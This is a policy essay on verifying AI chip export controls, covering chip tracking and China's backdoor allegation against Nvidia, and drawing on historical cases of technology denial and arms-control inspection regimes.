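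Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door for remote control, according to The Independent's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*. The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that within two weeks Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work.

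Beijing may have used the alleged back door as a pretext, since it also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But customers can suspect a back door even if none exists, because they can't see everything a chip's built-in software does. For all they know, a chip that can prove its location to an American server could also do more. China's government would also have been careless to ignore a bill in Congress that called for trackers.

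The bill has since become milder. In July 2025, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft did not require a remote off switch and postponed more invasive measures until after a study. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that doesn't force companies to install location tracking and would allow periodic audits at the customer's site instead, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that scheduled audits give the customer time to move the chips.

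Eastland reports that the bill would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By 4 December 2026 it was close to becoming law. The last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with the Match Act and a third measure that would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Trump administration had commented on the three measures in November without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

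In March 2026 the chip industry's American trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account.

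Nvidia announced a tracking requirement of its own on 30 November, the day before its chief executive faced Congress. Companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, so that Nvidia can verify chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program with public code runs on the customer's servers, collects data and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. On newer chips, a coded proof confirms that the hardware is genuine.

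This means Nvidia now collects chip locations for the American government's use, which is roughly what Beijing said it feared. It doesn't vindicate the Chinese regulator, though, because customers install the program themselves and can read its code.

### Do export controls build the tools?

A system for catching chip smugglers could later check compliance with a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that export controls let governments test, on a narrow problem, methods that a broader AI agreement would need. Its examples include video tours of data centres in which a remote auditor tells the person with the camera where to go. Without the controls, Nvidia would have had little reason to build a tracking service, and Congress little reason to demand one.

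I find this fairly convincing about the techniques. An inspectorate that knew how often location checks fail, or how customers try to mislead an auditor on video, would start with a real advantage. But the experience so far covers only 100,000 chips, about half of 1% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count.

The argument is weaker for China's chips. American trackers go on American chips in countries where Washington allows those chips, and fewer of them will be in China. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 there, and the new bills would keep out anything better. The trackers may show that a chip has left Malaysia, which is useful, but they won't reveal anything about the Huawei chips that replace it. They also won't show China anything about the chips in American data centres.

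A company in Malaysia also accepts a tracker because it would otherwise lose its supply of chips. Washington had similar leverage over Chinese buyers while they depended on Nvidia, and could have offered them chips if they agreed to checks on how the chips were used. Baker and colleagues suggest something like this. If inspectors could verify how a buyer used its chips, the United States could replace some blanket bans with conditions, and American companies could sell more. The offer becomes less attractive as Huawei improves, so supporters of the idea have reason to try it soon.

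### Devices that neither side has to trust

The usual remedy for distrust is to design the device together, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, monitors the instructions going in and out, and blocks any that break an agreed rule. The design would be public, so each country's engineers could look for hidden functions. Changing the rules would require several parties' approval, so Washington could not quietly add an off switch. The processor would also check instructions locally, without reporting what the chip was working on.

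The on-chip version of this idea requires the chipmaker's cooperation, and a Chinese buyer would still have to trust Nvidia to build what the public design describes. Network taps and power meters avoid much of that difficulty because they sit outside the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could fit some versions to their existing chips, whoever made them. External devices therefore suit a world with two supply chains best, since the same kind of meter could be used with an Nvidia chip in Texas and a Huawei chip in Guizhou.

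The host country could make many identical monitoring devices and let visiting inspectors choose at random which to install and which to take home and dismantle. If a tenth of the devices had a hidden flaw, and dismantling a flawed device always revealed it, dismantling 30 would give inspectors about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Each country could also make its own power meters to a shared design, since they don't need cutting-edge chips.

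Harack and colleagues propose adding a data centre that both countries have verified, perhaps on neutral ground. Each country could send it encrypted records from its own sites, and the centre would report only whether the records complied with the agreement. If this worked, neither country would see how far the other had got, which would also reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

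None of these devices helps with undeclared chips. Companies with smuggled chips have good reason to stay silent, so a workable agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared at the start. Washington would then be forgiving the smuggling that its tracking laws are meant to stop, but without an amnesty the initial count would leave out chips that inspectors might never find.

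## What earlier excluded states did

In the mid-1920s, Allied inspectors searched German factories for banned weapons while German pilots trained in secret at an airfield in southern Russia. Germany had found a partner whose territory the inspectors could not enter.

Germany is one of six cases that show what states have done when others shut them out of a technology. For most of the six, historians can now read government archives to learn what the state had decided before others cut it off, but nobody can yet do that for China and AI.

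| Case | What others withheld | Threat it already saw | Other route | Time taken | Did it join common rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany after 1919** | Aircraft, tanks, heavy artillery, submarines, poison gas | Poland and France | Secret work in Soviet Russia | About ten years to new prototypes and trained officers | Briefly, in a 1935 naval agreement that it dropped in 1939 |
| **Britain, 1946–58** | American nuclear secrets | The Soviet Union | Its own wartime knowledge | Under six years to a bomb | Yes |
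| **China, 1959–64** | A Soviet sample bomb, data and experts | The United States | Plants and training the Soviets had already provided | Just over five years to a bomb | Yes, but not until 1992 |
| **India, 1974–2008** | Nuclear fuel and equipment | China, later Pakistan | Its own industry and other suppliers | 24 years to its next test | Partly, from 2008 |
| **China in space since 2011** | Work with NASA | The United States | Its own industry, Russia, Europe | 11 years to a finished space station | It already had, in 1983 |
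| **Soviet computing, 1949–94** | Advanced computers and chipmaking machines | The United States | Copying, theft and smuggling | It never caught up | Yes, on arms, from the 1960s |

### Germany's bases in Russia

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles cut Germany's army to 100,000 men and forbade the country to produce the weapons in the table. In *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, the historian Ian Ona Johnson traces how the army's leaders got around these limits. They were motivated partly by the loss of German land to the new state of Poland under the treaty. In August 1920, with the Red Army close to Warsaw, General Hans von Seeckt secretly told his senior officers that Poland "must and will be wiped off the map". Soviet Russia was just as hostile to Poland, and it needed German engineers to modernise an arms industry that civil war had ruined.

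From 1922 the German army invested in factories in Russia, including an aircraft plant near Moscow and a chemical weapons complex near Samara. In 1925 it leased the airbase at Lipetsk, and it later ran a poison gas site and a tank school with the Red Army. The arrangement let the Germans test prototypes and keep their specialists in practice while the Soviets studied German technology.

All this was a poor substitute for working openly at home. Several of the factories disappointed their backers, largely because Russia was so poor and chaotic. The tank school taught just over 200 German and Soviet students over several summers. Versailles kept the German army small for more than a decade, but it didn't stop German officers and engineers from learning. By the early 1930s they had dozens of aircraft prototypes, new tanks and a plan to expand quickly to 21 divisions. Within two years of taking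 power in 1933, Hitler had tripled the army.

The victors stopped enforcing the Treaty of Versailles, which complicates its frequent use as proof that isolation backfires. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed arms shipments to the German military from German-funded plants in Russia, and the scandal brought down the German government. The next month, at Britain's request, the Allies withdrew their inspectors, who concluded in their final report that Germany had never fully disarmed. Johnson blames the failure of Britain and France to act together. The British had come to see Germany as a possible partner, while the French still saw it as a future enemy. Advocates of denial can reasonably call this bad enforcement. Their critics can reply that the policy required the two governments to agree about Germany for decades, and their agreement lasted less than ten years.

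### Two allies cut off partway

Britain and China each lost an ally's help while learning to build a nuclear weapon.

British scientists showed in 1940 and 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, then worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build one. The McMahon Act of 1946 ended this cooperation, and in January 1947 Britain made plans for its own bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. The act may not fully explain those plans, because the prime minister, Clement Attlee, had already written within weeks of Hiroshima that only the threat of a bomb in return could protect London from atomic attack.

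Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, nearly six years after deciding to build one. The Americans had needed about three years, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, about four. British engineers had to rediscover much that the Americans already knew, but Britain was also nearly bankrupt after the war and would have been slow anyway. The UK Defence Journal quotes Leonard Owen, an engineer on the project, calling the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it made the British think for themselves. But people often speak well of obstacles they have overcome. One month after the British test, the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, which put Britain behind again.

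Britain then used its progress to get American help back. It tested far more powerful weapons in 1957, and in July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange classified information on the use and production of nuclear weapons (CVCE, *US–UK mutual defence agreement (Washington, 3 July 1958)*). British officials told the historian John Baylis that many American scientists, intelligence officials and politicians agreed with President Eisenhower that the McMahon Act had been a mistake. Britain had cared more about having a bomb than about independence, and after the agreement it gave up much of that independence by adapting American warhead designs and buying American missiles.

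China's leaders approved a nuclear weapons programme on 15 January 1955, more than four years before Moscow refused them a sample bomb. The American government had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War, and Mao Zedong did not want to rely on Soviet protection. He also expected a bomb to raise China's standing in the world, according to a blog from the Wilson Center, an American research institute.

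In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) used Chinese and Russian archives to explain why Moscow first helped China's nuclear program and then stopped. Nikita Khrushchev needed Mao's support against rivals in the Kremlin, so he offered help with civilian nuclear energy in 1954 and with weapons in 1957. By 1958 his position was secure. When China shelled a Taiwanese-held island without consulting him, he began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war.

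The Soviet Central Committee's *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959) gave a different reason for withholding the sample bomb and its technical data. It said supplying them could endanger the arms talks then under way in Geneva. Even if this was partly an excuse, a government may have to exclude an ally from cooperation to reach an agreement with an enemy.

By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear experts had left China. Moscow had promised to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects. Nine were complete that September, and another nine had to close because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over. China had given itself eight years to develop a bomb, in a project it named 596 after the date of the Soviet refusal, June 1959. It succeeded in October 1964, after five years and four months.

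Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal may have slowed China's nuclear program considerably while strengthening Mao's determination. They also say that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues instead that China did not depend on Soviet aid, because it was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. But that doesn't show that China could have managed without the aid. By then 233 Soviet experts had already helped to design and build its nuclear industry, and about 260 Chinese had received training.

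Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal a blunder because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left Moscow without leverage. In 1963, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China denounced the treaty and went on to test in the atmosphere until 1980.

### India's 34 years

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and said the test was for peaceful purposes such as mining and digging canals. Raja Ramanna, who had led the test team, confirmed in 1997 that it was a weapons test (Hafeez 2024, *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test*). China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, so India felt threatened long before other states excluded it.

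India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter rules for sales. India lost access to fuel and equipment from the United States, Canada and other countries. The Tribune's *1974 curbs pushed India to nuclear self reliance* reports on a memoir by the Indian nuclear scientist R. Chidambaram, who argued that other countries would have imposed the restrictions whether or not India had tested. Chidambaram worked on the test, so he had an interest in believing this, but he may be right.

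In *Ploughshares and Swords*, the historian Jayita Sarkar disputes the popular view that India's nuclear programme was inward-looking. Indian scientists and engineers had good connections abroad and obtained technology, materials and information through many channels. In the 1980s, for example, France supplied fuel for an American-built power station after the United States stopped.

India generated much less electricity because of its exclusion. In the mid-1980s it planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but in 2000 it had less than 3,000. By 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity because of a uranium shortage. Mismanagement explains some of the shortfall, but output rose once India could import fuel again.

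The weapons programme also moved slowly, since India did not test again until 1998, but export controls are harder to credit for that delay. Sarkar writes that a basic assumption of the non-proliferation system was that any country able to make nuclear weapons will certainly make them, and that India contradicted it by not building an arsenal straight after 1974. If India was in no hurry to build weapons, the programme may have moved slowly even without the controls.

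On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had formally pledged not to pass sensitive nuclear technology to others, according to The Quint's *How BJP Came to Power 20 Yrs Ago*. It also agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, but not its military ones. The United States had organised India's exclusion and then led the campaign to end it, largely because it wanted India as a partner against China. According to Sood's *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*, the exemption encouraged India to apply to all four main export-control groups. India had joined three by 2018, but China has kept it out of the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself.

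### Space stations and copied computers

In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which barred NASA from most bilateral work with China. Beijing had already approved a programme leading to a crewed space station in 1992, and it launched its first small space laboratory five months after the amendment, much too soon for the laboratory to have been a response. The dates therefore don't support the common claim that the amendment pushed China to build its own station. American opposition had kept China out of the International Space Station well before 2011, and that exclusion may have mattered more. The Chinese records that could settle the question are still closed.

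The amendment does not seem to have slowed China much either. China finished its space station in 2022, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples from the far side of the moon. It had never depended on NASA, so Congress had little to withhold. The amendment has mostly affected scientists, since Americans with NASA funding need special permission to work with the Chinese on lunar samples. Even a very broad ban can leave room for cooperation on a shared danger. In 2021, NASA exchanged orbital data with China to keep their spacecraft from colliding around Mars.

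Soviet computing is the best case for denying technology to a state. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used an informal body in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. Its lists came to include advanced computers and chipmaking machines. Each member could veto exceptions.

The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians and had been building its own computers since the early 1950s. At the end of the 1960s, its government decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of American computers from 1964, so that it could use the software written for them. Soviet-bloc factories began to produce the copies in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Chris Miller describes the same problem with chips in *Chip War* (2022). Soviet agents stole or smuggled Western designs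 and equipment, and officials told engineers to reproduce them exactly, but a copy was usually out of date by the time it worked. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, and Western estimates often put its lag at five to ten years.

The CoCom embargo does not fully explain why Soviet computing lagged. *How Not to Network a Nation* (Benjamin Peters, 2016) shows that Soviet ministries guarding their own power, not a Western embargo, defeated a plan for a national computer network. Soviet chipmakers also lacked a large consumer market to pay for steady improvement, and much of their output was unreliable. Historians can't cleanly separate the effects of the embargo from those of central planning. China's chipmakers face a comparable embargo, but they have the competition and demanding customers that Soviet chipmakers lacked.

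### States that would have tried anyway

Apart from the Soviet Union, each of these states largely got what it wanted, but that doesn't show that exclusion made them try harder. Governments mostly exclude states that already seem determined to get a capability, and those states are the most likely to get it whatever anyone else does.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 40 states could try to build a weapon. Ten are determined, and each has an 80% chance of success. The other 30 are half-hearted, and each has a 10% chance. Suppliers exclude eight of the determined states and, by mistake, three of the half-hearted ones. If exclusion makes no difference at all, the expected success rates are

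excluded states: (8 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1) ÷ 11 ≈ 61%

other states: (2 × 0.8 + 27 × 0.1) ÷ 29 ≈ 15%

In this example, excluded states succeed four times as often as the others, even though exclusion has no effect. If exclusion instead halved a state's chance of success, excluded states would still succeed about 30% of the time, twice as often as the others, so a policy that worked very well would appear to have backfired.

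The cases people remember add to the problem, because they tend to involve states that tested a weapon rather than states that quietly gave up. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions works better than the sanctions themselves. States that depend on the United States and believe the threat stop early, so sanctions fall mainly on states willing to bear them. In 1976, for example, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to withdraw civilian nuclear cooperation and military protection. None of the six cases could include a state like South Korea, because each begins after other states had already excluded the country.

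Dates are better evidence than success rates of whether denial created a state's ambition to build the technology itself. Mao chose to build a bomb before the Soviets refused to help, and China planned its space station 19 years before the Wolf Amendment. Denial did not clearly create the ambition in any of the six cases, although it may have strengthened it in Britain and China.

Evidence that denial slows programmes has a similar weakness. Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) found that successful nuclear weapons projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about 17 years if they began later. The slowdown coincided with much stricter export controls in the 1970s, but Hymans mostly blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists. Most of the early projects were also in countries with strong science and industry, which would have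 been faster under any rules.

### Access in exchange for inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made access to technology a reward. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they were promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

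Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect how that state uses the material. The buyer needs fuel and spare parts for as long as its reactors run, so it has a continuing reason to comply. The Soviet Union lost this kind of leverage over China when it withdrew all its assistance at once.

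In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to inspection and joined later that decade. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan gave them less reason to want a bomb. The selection problem applies here too, since a state that never wanted nuclear weapons gave up little by signing.

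Access also carried risks. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared sites, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work, but it needs each country's consent to use them. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

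Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would offer AI chips on much the same terms. But its inspectors would have a harder job, because computing leaves nothing like enriched uranium to measure.

### Fixed targets and moving ones

Each of these states feared a rival before others shut it out. Most also had another source of help. Germany got help from Soviet Russia and India from France, while Britain and China had learned a great deal before their allies cut them off. But the Soviet Union's computers fell behind even though it also feared a rival and had many ways around CoCom export controls.

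Part of the explanation may be that nuclear weapons don't become obsolete the way computers do. A bomb like those of 1945 can still destroy a city, so a state that builds one 20 years late still gets what it wanted. A computer that was advanced in 1965 was nearly useless by 1985, so a state that took years to copy each model could never catch up.

AI resembles both. The frontier keeps moving, so denial could help keep a rival behind it. But an AI system that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus remains dangerous after better systems exist, and developers need less and less computing power to build one. A country that always stayed a year behind would still get such a system, a year after the leader did. Denial is therefore more promising for preserving a military or economic lead than for stopping a particular danger from spreading.

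Excluded states could still reach agreements later. The Soviet Union signed arms treaties with the United States while CoCom was still restricting its trade. Britain and India regained access when the United States had its own reasons to want them as partners, and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. None of these three had to give up its nuclear weapons in return. States that exclude a rival to keep it from gaining a capability may therefore be able to reach agreement with it only after it has gained that capability.

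Six cases are too few to support a general rule. Even if the result depended on only four conditions (an existing threat, knowledge gained before the cut-off, an outside partner and a fast-moving technology), each either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and six cases could cover at most six of them. Four of the cases also concern weapons programmes under government control, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI and sell it to the public. The cases do count against the claims that denial will stop a determined state or that it always makes one stronger. But we can't use them to estimate how far US chip controls will hold China back, since even for Soviet computing, with the archives open, historians can't say how much of the lag CoCom caused.

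## How rivals reached arms control agreements

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both could save a great deal of money by doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let a rival's inspectors look wherever they like because inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating may also learn how to attack it. They find fear of cheating an incomplete explanation for the lack of agreements, because an honest state could prove its honesty by allowing such inspections.

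### How much an inspector may see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build a new weapon and another tries to detect it. Without an agreement, the first builds the weapon to get better terms, and the second may respond with an arms race or a war. With an agreement, the first holds back and the second rewards it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps its word if

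(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other state detects work that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the reward a cheater would lose, G is its gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. With these invented values, the expected gain from cheating is 5, so the other state needs at least a 44% chance of detecting unfinished work. If the weapon were worth 100 instead of 60, the other state would need at least an 89% chance.

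Spies and satellites may be enough to detect cheating. If they aren't, the state being monitored has to admit inspectors, who may also notice where its air defences are or how few shells its army has. At some point they would learn so much that their own government would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose inspectors reach that point once they have enough access for a 60% chance of detecting cheating. If the weapon is worth 60, any chance between 44% and 60% suits both states, but if it is worth 100, no level of access suits both. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon.

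Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out even if he had nothing to hide, but senior American officials took his refusal as evidence of hidden weapons. A Chinese refusal to open data centres to inspectors would be just as hard to interpret.

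Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting other secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. When armed forces and companies use the technology widely, each inspection also reveals more about their other activities. Vaynman and Volpe tested this explanation on 24 military technologies.

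| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles after about 1970: satellites could check the limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on spies, or restricted where inspectors could go |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

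They call the last combination a "dead zone". For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When Washington and Moscow discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration said the disclosures needed to verify a ban could be an "unacceptable risk".

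### Counting from outside

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a dockyard that spies could watch. The British Admiralty later wrote that there could be "no real doubt" about how many ships a country had. Spies could miss a slightly overweight ship, but the Admiralty thought they would notice a large excess.

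The same governments could not agree to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so inspectors would have had to go inside factories. Britain refused such inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that it feared France would stop trusting its promise of protection. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

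Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage under the Washington Naval Treaty. American codebreakers read its delegation's telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60%. Japan got that ratio and a freeze on new American and British bases in much of the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. Japan then built the battleship *Yamato*, almost twice the treaty's weight limit, behind screens that helped to hide its size from foreign navies. Compliance with the treaty was fairly easy to check, but this did not keep Japan in it once Japan no longer accepted its share.

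The 1963 test ban also covered only tests that outsiders could detect. A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far away, but a small underground test is hard to distinguish from an earthquake at a distance. The Americans wanted seven inspections of suspicious tremors a year if underground tests were to be banned too. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspections as a cover for spying and offered at most three. The two governments and Britain therefore left underground tests out of the treaty. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

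In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union rejected the inspections this would have involved. In 1972 the two countries signed the SALT I agreements, which did not include inspections. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against them. Each country would check the other's compliance using its own national technical means, mainly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately hide missiles from them.

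Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles. In 1962, American intelligence reported that Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971, the Soviets had put many of their missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Both the satellites and the silos probably mattered, since analysts could use satellite images to count the silos.

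SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count them, but it did not limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on each missile, so their warhead numbers rose sharply while their launchers stayed within the limits. A cap on AI chips could fail in a similar way, because better training methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of chips.

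### Letting inspectors in

In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations agency own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. It would have inspectors in every country, and no government could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing bombs, and set up controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

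The trade-off was severe for the Soviet Union. It was a closed country facing the only power with atomic bombs, and foreign inspectors would have seen factories and railways that American bombers might attack. The Baruch Plan was also harder to verify because it aimed for zero bombs. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any. By the same logic, a complete ban on frontier AI would need closer monitoring than a cap.

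Besides inspections, another obstacle was that Stalin had ordered a crash nuclear programme in August 1945, and the plan would have stopped it while the United States still had its bombs. That objection would have remained even if inspectors could learn only whether the Soviet Union was complying. Vaynman and Volpe's categories don't explain the plan's failure, since nuclear technology was much the same by their measures in 1968, when states began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepting inspections.

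The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably verify compliance, because the mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors visit American plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

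The United States resolved much of the dispute over inspections by asking for less access. From 1986 it proposed permanent monitoring at one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors were stationed outside a missile plant in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. The treaty also allowed visits to other declared sites. The two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001.

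Soviet leaders had also changed their minds. According to Coe and Vaynman, they decided that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not weaken the country much. Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in 1985, and Vaynman argues in a later book that leadership changes and other political upheavals can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The new leader and the new inspection plan arrived within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more, and better sensors alone might not have led to an agreement under one of Gorbachev's predecessors.

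### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Washington did not ratify the treaty, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit. The accusation relied on seismic readings taken far from the test site. Many seismologists thought these were misleading, because the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. A bomb of the same size therefore produced a stronger reading in Kazakhstan.

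To settle the matter, each country let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for another on 14 September. The visitors measured the explosion's yield, or the energy it released, from close by. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast it shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave, and the Americans could work out the yield from it because they had already studied the rock. Both countries also recorded the explosions at distant seismic stations, which helped them calibrate seismic measurement, a less intrusive method.

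A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up electrical signals that gave clues about the bomb's design, so the two sides used equipment to block those signals. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they signed it.

The experiment is a good model for AI because an analyst who knew only Nvidia's chips would have the same trouble judging a data centre full of Huawei's. Each country could run an agreed training task in one of its own data centres while the other measured the power use and network traffic. Choosing what to measure would be harder than it was for nuclear tests, though. Yield is a single number that reveals little about a weapon's design, while a measurement of a training run might reveal more than the other country needed to know.

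### Germs and gases

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons without providing for inspections. Equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and biotechnology companies and laboratories around the world use it. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the truth only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection scheme, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

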